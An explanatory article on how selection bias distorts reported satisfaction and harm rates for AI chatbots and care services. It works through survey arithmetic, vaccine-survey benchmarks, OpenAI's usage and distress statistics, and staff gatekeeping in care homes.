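# Selection bias in satisfaction and safety evaluations of AI systems

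## How selection changes a reported rate

Most published figures about how an AI system treats its users are rates, such as the share of users who say they are satisfied with a chatbot or the share of conversations in which it gave dangerous advice. The developer has usually heard from only some of the users or read only some of the conversations, but readers take the rate to describe everyone who uses the system.

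A reported rate will be wrong if the users counted differ from the rest in what the rate measures. This error, called selection bias, is the difference between the rate for the people or conversations included and the rate for the whole group, when the way they were included caused the difference. Much of the measured evidence comes from pollsters, hospitals and care homes, which encountered the problem long before chatbots existed, but the arithmetic is the same for chat logs.

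### From the target population to the answers

Suppose a developer wants to know how many of last month's users were satisfied. Those users are the target population, meaning all the users (or conversations) that the figure claims to describe. The developer cannot write to all of them, so it works from a list called the sampling frame, perhaps the account holders who gave an email address. The developer emails some of the people on the list, and some of those people answer.

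People drop out at every link of this chain, and each loss can introduce bias. Anyone who used the chatbot without an account is missing from the frame. If an employee picks the invitees by hand, satisfied customers may get more of the invitations. People who ignore the email may feel differently from those who reply. Nonresponse is the failure to get an answer from someone who was asked or could have left a rating. *Selection bias in web surveys* (2010) treats gaps in the frame and people's own decisions to take part as separate sources of bias. This distinction is useful because a remedy for one does nothing for the other; reminders, for example, don't reach people who were never on the list.

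The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which tracked life during the COVID-19 pandemic, has unusually good documentation of each link. The target was 255 million adults in 144 million households. The frame consisted of the households on the bureau's master list for which it had a mobile number or email address, about 81% of the list. The bureau invited roughly a million people per wave, and about 75,000 responded. It drew the invitees at random, so that link should have introduced no systematic bias. The other two links could have introduced bias because they depended on whether the bureau had contact details for a household and whether the person invited chose to respond.

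The same chain applies to a safety figure. The target population might be all conversations that real users had with the deployed system. The frame is the developer's log, which may leave out deleted chats. Reviewers receive part of that log and label only part of what they receive.

### The arithmetic of a biased rate

Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 users, 700 of whom are satisfied. If 30% of the satisfied users and 10% of the others reply, the developer receives 210 replies from satisfied users and 30 from the rest. The satisfaction rate among respondents is 210 out of 240, or 87.5%, which is 17.5 percentage points above the true rate of 70%, even though everyone answered honestly and the replies were counted correctly.

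A short formula covers the general case. Give each person a chance of inclusion, *p*, and an outcome, *Y*, which is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for anyone else. Then, leaving aside the luck of who happens to reply on the day:

**bias = covariance of *p* and *Y* ÷ average of *p***

The covariance measures how much the two quantities move together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the average of *p* × *Y* is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average of *p* is 240/1,000 = 0.24 and the average of *Y* is 0.7, so the product of the averages is 0.168. The covariance is therefore 0.21 − 0.168 = 0.042. Dividing it by the average of *p* gives 0.042 ÷ 0.24 = 0.175, the same 17.5 points.

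A low response rate does not by itself cause bias. If every user had a 5% chance of answering, whatever their opinion, the covariance in the formula would be zero and so would the expected bias. Raising the response rate does not necessarily reduce bias either. If satisfied and dissatisfied users had answered at 60% and 20%, the developer would have received twice as many replies and the same 87.5% satisfaction rate. For a yes-or-no outcome, the odds in the sample equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio between the two groups' chances of answering. Here the true odds of satisfaction are 7 to 3 and satisfied users are three times as likely to answer, so the odds among the replies are 7 to 1.

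The same steps apply to a harm rate. Suppose a system has 10,000 conversations and 200 of them are harmful, so the prevalence of harm (the share of all conversations in which it occurs) is 2%. Suppose also that harmful conversations have a 5% chance of reaching a reviewer and the others a 10% chance, perhaps because users who had a bad experience delete their chats more often. Reviewers then see 10 harmful conversations and 980 harmless ones, a harm rate of about 1%. The error is only one percentage point, compared with 17.5 in the satisfaction survey, but it halves the estimated amount of harm. When an outcome is rare, the reported rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the ratio of inclusion chances, so it makes more sense to judge the error in proportion to the true rate than in percentage points.

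Selection can raise or lower a reported rate, depending on who or what is missing. If reviewers instead work from conversations that users have reported, harmful ones will probably be over-represented. With a 20% chance of inclusion for harmful conversations and 2% for the rest, reviewers see 40 harmful conversations among 236, so a true prevalence of 2% appears as about 17%. If the response rates in the satisfaction example are swapped, so that unhappy users are more likely to answer, a true satisfaction rate of 70% appears as about 44%. In hospital surveys, sicker patients seem to be disproportionately missing, which tends to push scores up, but selection does not always make results look better. For each figure, one has to ask which people or conversations were left out and how they would have changed the result.

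### Why a huge sample does not help

Collecting more data does not remove the bias. If the satisfaction survey went to a million users with the same habits, 240,000 would reply and the result would still be 87.5%. Only the margin of error, the usual allowance for chance in sampling, would change. It would shrink from about 4 points either way to about 0.1, making the same wrong result look much more precise.

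Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, put this into an exact identity. It starts from the covariance formula, with one change: in place of each person's chance of inclusion it uses a 1 or a 0 for whether the person actually ended up in the data. Splitting the covariance into a correlation and two standard deviations then gives:

**error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ**

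Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is large when people differ a lot. ρ is the correlation between being in the data and having the outcome, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. Its sign gives the direction of the bias. In the satisfaction survey, *f* is 0.24, σ is about 0.46 and ρ is about 0.21, and the formula's three terms multiply back to 0.175.

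The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the data were collected. The number of responses affects the error only through *f*, the fraction of the population in the data. A quarter of a million responses would cover about a tenth of one percent of American adults. At that fraction, the middle term is around 32, so even a very small correlation produces a large error.

A random draw avoids this by keeping the correlation ρ tiny. In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The evaluator controls who is selected and can correct for unequal chances. In the simplest version, everyone has the same chance, so ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1 divided by the square root of the population, or 0.001 for a million users. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, nothing keeps ρ that small, and in a large population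 it is extremely unlikely to be.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be about as inaccurate. It is approximately *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by ρ². With a correlation of 0.05, data on half of all eligible American voters, some 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400. The 240,000 replies in the satisfaction example have an effective sample size of about seven. From a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for stated support for Donald Trump. The minus sign means that the survey under-counted his support. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people carry about as much information on Trump's vote share as answers from 400 people drawn at random.

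Nobody can work out ρ from the sample alone, because the sample has no direct information about how the people in it differ from those left out. Measuring the bias requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result.

### The test on US vaccine surveys

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided a benchmark of this kind during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign by counting the doses that states reported. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared this count with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

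| Survey | How people came into it | Typical responses | Error in May 2021 (range if the CDC count is off by 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Random daily sample of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points (14–20) |
| Census Household Pulse | Random sample of households with a known mobile number or email | 75,000 a wave | 14 points (11–17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | Standing panel recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points (1–7) |

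The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the intervals of the two big surveys almost always missed it. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10. By May, Household Pulse's effective sample size was over 99% smaller than its nominal size. On the figures above, a correlation (ρ) of only about 0.01 is enough to make a survey like Facebook's wrong by about 16 points.

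The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree. Their share of respondents was nearly 20 points below their share of the population, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. The survey's weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population, did not correct for education. But education can't explain all of the error, since Household Pulse weighted on education and race and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence also played a part, and neither survey weighted on those.

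The stage at which selection enters also matters. For a fixed correlation, the error relative to that of a random sample grows with the square root of the population where self-selection begins. If the fifth of households that the Census Bureau could not contact differed from the rest, that population is all 255 million adults, and the multiplier is about 16,000. If the frame was sound and only nonresponse was skewed, the population is the million people invited, and the multiplier falls to 1,000. About half of the panel members whom Axios–Ipsos approached took part, so its population at that stage may have been as small as 2,000, with a multiplier of 45. These are worst-case figures, because biases at different stages can cancel out, but they suggest that a gap in the frame is more dangerous than skewed nonresponse when the target population is large.

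Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two of them missed the CDC figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same ordering in India as in the United States, but even the more accurate survey, a designed survey of about 2,700, had an average error of 14%, compared with 37% for the Facebook-based survey (median sample 25,000).

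In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the US Facebook survey, disputed an earlier version of the vaccine analysis. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said that it was meant to spot trends and compare places, and that a steady bias need not undermine either use. They simulated how large a random national sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst date, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. The claim that a quarter of a million responses are only as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people therefore holds for the national rate, but not for every use of the data.

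This seems right for rankings but is harder to defend for trends, because a constant pattern of selection does not produce a constant error. Reinhart and Tibshirani show this with a simple model in which half the population is keen on vaccines, while the other half is half as likely to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. In this model, a true rate of 30% appears as 36%, and a true rate of 60% appears as 72%. Nobody's willingness to answer has changed, yet the error has doubled and the survey has overstated the rise. In the satisfaction example, the survey understates the rise. If true satisfaction climbs from 70% to 80% while users keep their answering habits, the reported figure goes from 87.5% to about 92%, less than half of the real improvement. A biased tracker can therefore get the direction of a change right if answering habits stay the same, but its estimate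 of the size is much less reliable.

### Selection is not the only reason for a wrong answer

All of this assumes that the recorded answers are true. When they aren't, the problem is measurement error, which can look exactly like selection bias in the results. Reinhart and Tibshirani separate the two with two thought experiments, in both of which half of a population has been vaccinated. In the first, an interviewer visits a perfect random sample and everyone takes part, but the interviewer is so intimidating that they all say yes. The estimate is 100%, with no selection bias. In the second, only vaccinated people complete a voluntary survey, and the question is so confusing that half of them misread it and answer no. The estimate is 50%, which is correct despite extreme selection bias.

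Real surveys of dependent people come close to the case of the intimidating interviewer. I Advance Senior Care's *Measuring resident satisfaction more accurately* describes a series of nursing home studies by the Borun Center at the University of California, Los Angeles. Residents tended to answer favourably when asked if they were satisfied with a service, despite known problems with their care. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, a tendency to agree regardless of the question. In one study, services improved markedly in the ways residents had said they wanted, but their satisfaction answers did not change. A better sample would not have fixed this. The center instead asked residents how many times a day they would like help getting to the bathroom and how many times they got it. A resident who wants help three times and gets it once scores −2 without having to criticise anybody.

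*Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment* (Lloyd, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on how patients rate their treatment, lists nonresponse and acquiescence as separate causes of the high scores that such surveys tend to produce. A 90% satisfaction rate could come from either, or from good care. Similarly, a reported safety rate can be wrong even when the conversations were drawn at random, because a reviewer or an automated classifier can label a harmful conversation harmless.

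For the vaccine surveys, Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, so it reflects any false answers as well as selection. The two big surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the options. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that this may have made it easier for unvaccinated people to answer honestly, but they had no trial comparing the two wordings in the same population. Some unknown part of the 17-point overestimate may therefore come from people claiming a dose they never had, though the unrepresentative Facebook sample is a good reason to think that selection caused much of it.

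## Deciding which users and conversations the figure describes

Evaluators must choose a target population before they can measure selection bias. For an AI system, the developer must decide whose use counts (everyone who ever tried the chatbot, or only last week's users), over what period, and whether to count users, conversations or messages. Two careful evaluators who choose differently can correctly publish very different rates from the same log.

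### Users, conversations and messages

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot in a given week. Ninety are light users with one conversation each, and 60% of those conversations are satisfactory. The other ten are heavy users with 50 conversations each, of which 95% are satisfactory.

An evaluator who counts conversations finds 54 + 475 = 529 satisfactory ones out of 590, or about 90%. An evaluator who averages the 100 users' individual rates gets (90 × 60% + 10 × 95%) ÷ 100, or about 64%. Even with no missing data, the two results differ by 26 points because ten users had 500 of the 590 conversations.

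The covariance formula for selection bias also gives this gap, with the number of conversations each person had in place of their chance of inclusion. This works because drawing conversations at random from a log selects users with a chance proportional to how much they use the system. The covariance between use and satisfaction is about 1.54 and the average user has 5.9 conversations, so the gap is 1.54 ÷ 5.9, or about 0.26. An evaluator who has such a sample but wants the rate for users can correct for this by weighting each conversation by one divided by the number of conversations its user had.

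The conversation rate suits questions about the system's total output, and the user rate suits questions about people. The 90% would mislead a company that wants to know whether its typical customer is happy. People tend to use a product more when it works for them, so counting conversations will usually make satisfaction look higher. When measuring harm, counting conversations could instead make the system look worse, if people in distress talk to a chatbot for hours and so make up a larger share of the log than of the users.

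A third option is to count the users who had at least one unsatisfactory conversation. If the outcomes of conversations are independent, a heavy user in the example has a 92% chance of having at least one during the week, compared with 40% for a light user. The count would then include about 45% of all users, and nearly all of the most satisfied ones. It also grows with the length of the period, so it means little unless the period is stated.

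For OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and classified one message from each, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. OpenAI now publishes a regularly updated successor called Signals. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals samples messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight and results in "some variations in reported shares". A change in a topic's share between the two sources may therefore come partly from the switch from sampling conversations to sampling messages.

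### OpenAI's figures on signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users and the share of messages that show signs of serious distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators, including suicidal thoughts) |
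| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users flagged is three to seven times the share of messages flagged, because one flagged message is enough to count a user, while everything else that user writes that week adds to the total number of messages. In the suicide row, the message figure also covers a wider range of signs than the user figure. Under the narrower definition, the share of messages could only be lower, so the true ratio between the two shares is at least three.

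The other two rows allow a rough check on the cause of the gap. In July 2025, Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. Dividing 26 by the ratio of the share of users flagged to the share of messages flagged gives the number of flagged messages per flagged user, about four a week for psychosis or mania and five for emotional attachment. These estimates are loose because OpenAI rounded 0.01% to one significant digit.

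The shares can also be converted into numbers of people or messages. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) applied the 0.15% to more than 800 million weekly users to get about 1.2 million people. On the July traffic, 0.05% of messages would be about nine million a week. Readers told "0.05% of messages" will probably come away with a different idea of the problem from readers told "over a million people every week", although both descriptions come from the same announcement.

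The share also depends on the period it covers. Assuming a steady user base, a weekly share of 0.15% could mean a yearly share of 0.15%, if the same people showed these signs every week, or close to 8%, if different people did so each week.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially, because small differences in how it measures such rare events greatly affect the result. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000.

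These are estimates of how many users show signs of distress, not of how often ChatGPT responded badly. On responses, OpenAI reported that its new model complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and said that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give the number who received a bad response.

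Later publications have not updated the prevalence figure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, mentioned more than 900 million weekly users but did not give a new estimate of how many show signs of distress. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the old 0.15% to the new user count and got over 1.35 million people a week. The increase from 1.2 million reflects only the larger number of users, and the rate may have changed as ChatGPT grew. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. This test score can't replace the prevalence estimate because the conversations did not involve real users.

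### People who have left

When a company reports on "our users", it usually means its current users, since they are the easiest to reach. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot and 400 quit within six months. If 30% of those who quit and 85% of the 600 who stayed were satisfied, a survey that reached every current user would show 85% satisfaction. The rate among all 1,000 people who started would be 63% (120 + 510 = 630 satisfied users).

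This is survivorship bias, the form of selection bias that arises when only those who remain are counted. Its size here is the share of users who quit multiplied by the difference between those who stayed and those who quit, or 0.4 × 55 = 22 points. The 85% is correct for current users but not for everyone who tries the product, the group that a hospital or school deciding whether to adopt the chatbot would probably want to know about.

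Users leaving can also create a false trend. Of the 600 who stayed, 90 are dissatisfied. If 60 of these stop using the system next month, satisfaction among current users rises from 85% to 94%, although nobody's experience has improved.

Usage figures have the same weakness. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The analysis left out banned users, under-18s and people who sent nothing in the 28 days after creating an account. OpenAI did not explain whether someone who was active in the first month and then quit counts as a zero or drops out of the average. Suppose 100 people each send ten messages a day at first, and six months later 60 of them send 15 a day and 40 have quit. The average rises by 50% if those who quit are left out, but falls from ten messages a day to nine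 if they count as zeros.

Chatterji and colleagues present evidence that some of the growth in ChatGPT use came from existing users sending more messages. They grouped users by when they signed up and found that messages per active user rose in every group. They attribute this to better models and to people discovering new uses. The average could also rise because light users left, but they also found that the total number of messages from the earliest group dipped during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and by 2025 was higher than ever. Departures can only reduce a fixed group's total, so the people who stayed must have been sending more.

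Their satisfaction measure is harder to interpret. An automated classifier checked the user's next message for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Either better answers or the departure of dissatisfied users would produce this rise. The measure also excludes people who stop writing after an answer. Some of them gave up in frustration and others had got what they needed, so the direction of that error is unknown.

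The best safeguard is to draw the sample from everyone who started in a given month and to follow up those who quit. If that is impossible, the developer can at least publish the share of users who stayed alongside the satisfaction rate. For example, if 60% stayed and 85% of them are satisfied, readers can work out that between 51% and 91% of all starters are satisfied. The lower figure assumes that everyone who quit was unhappy, and the higher figure assumes that they were all happy. The range is wide, so the 85% figure gives little information about satisfaction among everyone who tries the product.

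### What usage logs leave out

Logs can also leave people out. They record what people did without asking them anything, but developers remove several groups before analysing them, often to protect privacy. Chatterji and colleagues list the exclusions from their main sample of ChatGPT messages. The likely effects in the table below are inferences from who is missing, because the researchers did not classify those people's messages.

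| Left out of the sample | Which way this could push a result |
|---|---|
| People who opted out of having their messages used for training | Unknown. If they discuss more sensitive matters, harm will look rarer than it is |
| Deleted conversations | Harm will look rarer if people tend to delete distressing or embarrassing chats. If they are mostly tidying up, there may be little effect |
| Banned accounts | Misuse will look rarer, since misuse is an obvious reason for a ban |
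| Deactivated accounts | Satisfaction will probably look higher, since some of these people left unhappy |
| People who gave an age under 18 | Unknown for the overall rate, but harm to minors will be largely invisible |
| People using ChatGPT without logging in | Unknown. Many may be occasional users, whose satisfaction could be higher or lower |
| Business, enterprise and education plans | Work use will look rarer, and satisfaction may look slightly higher |

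The guess about business accounts rests on indirect evidence. In the same study, messages asking for information or advice scored higher on satisfaction than messages asking ChatGPT to produce something. Requests to produce something made up about 56% of work-related messages but 40% of all messages, so leaving out business accounts probably removes many of these lower-scoring requests. This assumes that employees on a company plan behave like people who use a personal account for work, which may not be true.

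The exclusion of minors depends on stated age, and some teenagers will have given a false one. OpenAI evidently doesn't rely on stated age alone for its own safeguards, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reported in October 2026 that a teen version also turns on when OpenAI estimates that a user is under 18. The article covered OpenAI's first report on teenage use, in which the company said that teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% used the chatbot for over three hours straight. These figures provide some of the missing information about teenagers, but they measure time spent, so they can't be added to a rate of satisfaction or harm among adults.

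Most of the exclusions carried over to Signals. OpenAI says it excludes people who opted out of training, under-18s, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts, and acknowledges that the absence of enterprise messages means the data "likely understate business use". It describes the age rule in two ways. Requiring a declared age of at least 18 would exclude accounts with no stated age, while removing users who report an age under 18 would keep them. OpenAI has since extended the data to September 2026, still only for plans that individuals manage themselves. The analysis of workplace use in OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* also omits its coding agent, Codex, which OpenAI thinks is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.

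Exclusions matter most when someone applies a rate from the remaining users to everyone. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that in June 2025 people sent 1,911 million messages a day that were unrelated to work. They multiplied the total for consumer plans, 2,627 million messages a day, by the non-work share in their sample, about 73%. The sample left out deleted conversations, minors and people who had opted out, so the estimate assumes that the excluded messages were about as likely to be related to work as the rest. With a non-work share as large as 73%, a modest difference in the excluded messages would not change the estimate much.

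Leaving out a small group of users can noticeably change the measured rate of a rare harm. Suppose a log omits a tenth of users, and 1% of the omitted users experience some harm, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The developer reports 0.2%, but the true rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%, which is 40% higher.

Developers often have good reasons for these exclusions. Analysing opted-out users' messages to improve a statistic would defeat the purpose of the opt-out. But a developer can still describe the population accurately, for example as "logged-in adults on personal plans who allowed their messages to be used for training", and can publish the size of each excluded group without reading anyone's messages. People who run care surveys can do the same when they leave out residents judged unable to answer.

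### Logged-in sessions and stateless tests

Many evaluations use no real conversations. A tester sends each question to the model separately through its programming interface and records the answer. Such a test is called stateless because the model has no memory of earlier exchanges. Someone using a chatbot through a personal account may get answers that depend on past chats or stored facts about them, so a stateless test may describe conversations that few users have.

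Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured the difference in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy back the answers. They then sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies, and the answers from users' accounts were more varied on all nine. When the prompt asked for companies, 93% of the API answers included Tesla and 91% included Patagonia, compared with 35% and 37% of the answers from users' accounts.

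The other four prompts came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. On one multiple-choice medical question, the models' answers to logged-in users covered all four options, including some that never appeared in the stateless runs. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the result shows that answers can change with the user, but not how often they do across a whole test.

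The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of personal history, because a chat product adds its own standing instructions to every message, and these may differ from what a tester sends through the programming interface. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by running 514 knowledge questions through the programming interface for ten simulated users, adding either someone's past conversations or a short personal profile. Scores varied more between these simulated users than between repeated stateless runs. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points separating the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user's score was below the lowest stateless score. Personal context alone can evidently change a model's answers, although both models tested are now old and newer ones may handle such context better.

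The direction of the error in a safety figure is unknown. A record of a user's earlier distress could make a model more careful, while a long friendly history could make it more compliant. Developers can bring their tests closer to real use by replaying production conversations through a new model, or by testing with simulated histories, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

An account's history can affect the result of a safety test, as a dispute over the teen version of ChatGPT shows. The Indian Express reported that Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, set up more than a dozen test accounts and found that parents often got late alerts or none when a teenager's account discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Alerts came through only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls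 were fully active, which can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked to a parent's for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. The tests are good evidence of what can happen on a new account, which matters because some teenagers will be in crisis in their first week. They can't show how often alerts fail across all teenage accounts, many of which have months of history.

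## Choosing respondents when staff control access to them

Evaluators may depend on someone else to reach the people whose experience they want to measure. A care home manager decides which residents a researcher can meet, and a doctor decides which patients get a questionnaire. Researchers call a person or organisation with this control a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers often know the people in their care well enough to guess who will complain, so their choices are more likely to be related to satisfaction than accidental omissions, such as those caused by lost email addresses. Most of the evidence comes from care homes and clinics, but the problem also affects AI products, because some AI companions and health devices reach older people through the same staff.

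### How staff shape a care survey

Suppose a researcher asks a care home for ten residents to interview about their care. If the manager picks them, the sample is curated, meaning chosen by judgement rather than at random. The manager may well think first of residents who are alert, talkative and on good terms with the staff. Even if the researcher chooses, the manager can still declare some residents too ill or too confused to take part.

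Staff can also influence when interviews take place, for instance by suggesting a day when the home is fully staffed. They can sit in on the interview, which may change what people say but doesn't change who is in the sample. When a resident can't answer, a member of staff may answer as a proxy, which means that staff are rating care they provide themselves.

Several of these things can happen in the same study even when staff are helpful. Researchers interviewed residents of two private nursing homes in south-east London about dignity, and in 2009 they published an account of how they had recruited them. Managers first judged 23 of the 86 residents (27%) ineligible. The researchers drew names at random from the rest, and the managers gave those residents information sheets and reply forms. So many people declined or could not give consent that the researchers had to repeat the draw several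 times. Of the eligible residents, 39 (45% of all residents) returned no form, six could not understand what they would be taking part in, and the researchers interviewed the remaining 18.

Because the managers also handed out and passed on the forms, the researchers could not tell how many of the 39 had decided for themselves. Five residents told the interviewer that they knew nothing about the study and had not filled in a form. Some may have forgotten, since ten of the 18 people who gave interviews could not at first remember the form or the information sheet either.

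Staff also affected the interviews. In most of them, the door stayed open or a staff member came in. Three times, staff eager to help woke a resident and sat them up for the interviewer, which left the resident tired and less willing to talk. Fifteen of the 18 residents seemed to feel free to criticise the home. The other three were uneasy, including a woman of 81 who described the night staff as impatient and then wondered aloud whether she should have said so.

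The researchers were reassured that managers had excluded relatively few people. Many of the exclusions were probably justified, since the researchers later found six more residents who could not consent. But if the satisfaction rate among the excluded 27% were 40 percentage points lower than among the other residents, leaving them out would raise the satisfaction figure by about 11 points.

Managers can also deny a researcher almost all access to respondents. In *Defenders against Threats or Enablers of Opportunities*, Scourfield (2012) describes trying to reach residents for a case study of the official reviews of older people's care in UK homes. He negotiated for a long time, mostly with care home managers, but got hardly any access to residents. He concluded that the residents had become "hard to reach" largely because the managers were defensive, and not necessarily because the residents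 had difficulty thinking or communicating. He preferred the word "screener" to "gatekeeper" because it is ambiguous. A screen can shelter, hide or sort people, and an outsider often can't tell which a manager is doing.

Refusals like these create selection between homes as well as within them. If defensive managers tend to run worse homes, the results from homes that let researchers in will look too good. Nocivelli et al. (2023), who reviewed 90 reports on including UK care home residents in research, point out that recruiting only through existing networks, such as lists of "research ready" homes, leaves out every home outside those networks. They also describe gatekeeping as something residents cannot control and may not know about.

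### Protective and self-interested motives

Staff often have good reasons to keep someone out of a survey. An interview can distress a person who is dying or recently bereaved, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to consent. But staff can also exclude people without good evidence that they need protecting. Cummerow, Strobel and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of digital home spirometer use and quality parameters*, studied a device that German patients used to measure their lung function at home. General practices recruited the 127 participants, and did not invite some older patients, assuming that the technology would overwhelm them. If the practices were right about those patients, the study will have unintentionally made the device look easier to use than it would be for the practices' patients as a whole.

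Self-interest is harder to document, because people seldom record it. One of the clearest cases, examined in court, involves the Australian hotel company Meriton. The review site TripAdvisor emailed Meriton's guests to ask for reviews, using addresses that Meriton supplied. In 2014 and 2015, Meriton added letters to the addresses of guests it expected to complain, so that the emails would never arrive. It also withheld the addresses of guests who had stayed during serious faults, such as a loss of hot water. Even if every review that appeared was honest, the overall impression was false, and in 2018 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Meriton to pay a penalty of A$3 million for misleading the public.

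Selection bias distorts the results in the same way whatever the staff's motive, but the best remedy may depend on the motive. Staff who are worried about a resident's welfare may be reassured if the interviewer has experience with dementia, if a relative can be present, or if the interview can stop at any time. These measures won't help if a manager wants a better score, and in that case the evaluator has to choose the respondents instead of the home.

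The two motives are often mixed. A carer may sincerely believe that a resident who complains all day is too upset to be interviewed. It is therefore safer to design a survey as if staff might be self-interested, without accusing anyone of it.

### A random draw from a filtered list

Evaluators sometimes let staff remove unsuitable people and then choose at random from the rest, as the London researchers did. The random choice prevents staff from picking individual respondents, but the sample still excludes anyone they removed.

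Suppose a home has 50 residents and staff exclude 15 of them from a survey. Of those 15, 50% are satisfied with their care, compared with 90% of the other 35. A survey team picks 20 of the 35 at random, and all 20 take part and answer honestly. On average, the team will find that 90% are satisfied, but the true figure for the home is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

Interviewing all 35 would not help, since the result would still be 90%. Weighting would not help much either, because nobody from the excluded group has answered. To use it, the team would have to find people on the list who closely resemble those left out, which is difficult if staff excluded people because they were different.

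The bias is 12 points (0.3 × 40), calculated the same way as for users who quit a chatbot. It would be negative if the excluded residents were happier than those included, for example because staff had left out very frail residents who received the most attention.

Readers can work out that the true rate is between 63% and 93% if the team publishes the number of exclusions, but not if it says only that it "randomly selected" the respondents.

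The team can reduce the error by asking someone from outside the home to reassess the excluded residents. Suppose six of the 15 turn out to be able to answer, and three of those six are satisfied. Adding these six to the list lowers the expected result to about 84%, which removes half of the error.

### How large the effect is in practice

Few studies have measured the effect directly. A good test would ask the same questions of two groups of residents, one nominated by staff and the other drawn at random from the whole home. Accounts of recruitment like those from London and from Scourfield show that gatekeepers keep people out, but they don't show how those people would have answered.

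The closest comparison is a 1993 paper by Ramsey and colleagues, in which American internists were rated by their professional colleagues. Some raters came from lists the internists supplied and others from lists their medical supervisors supplied. How the raters were chosen did not substantially bias the ratings.

This is a reason not to assume that hand-picking respondents always badly inflates results, but it may not apply to care homes. Residents depend on carers for basic help such as getting out of bed, while a doctor's colleagues don't depend on the doctor in that way. The doctor may also know less about colleagues' opinions than a carer knows about a resident's complaints.

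Other evidence is suggestive at best. Skar-Fröding, Clausen and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship between satisfaction with mental health services, personal recovery*, surveyed 292 people with psychosis at 39 clinical sites in Norway and found that 89% were moderately or highly satisfied with their services. Clinicians at those sites recruited the respondents and were instructed to ask everyone eligible, but the researchers have no record of how many people the clinicians asked. Skar-Fröding and colleagues say this could explain the high satisfaction.

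In a Dutch study that used the same questionnaire, about 81% of participants scored in the moderate or high range. The Dutch team recruited people in a similar way and its participants were younger, so the eight-point gap does not measure the effect of gatekeeping.

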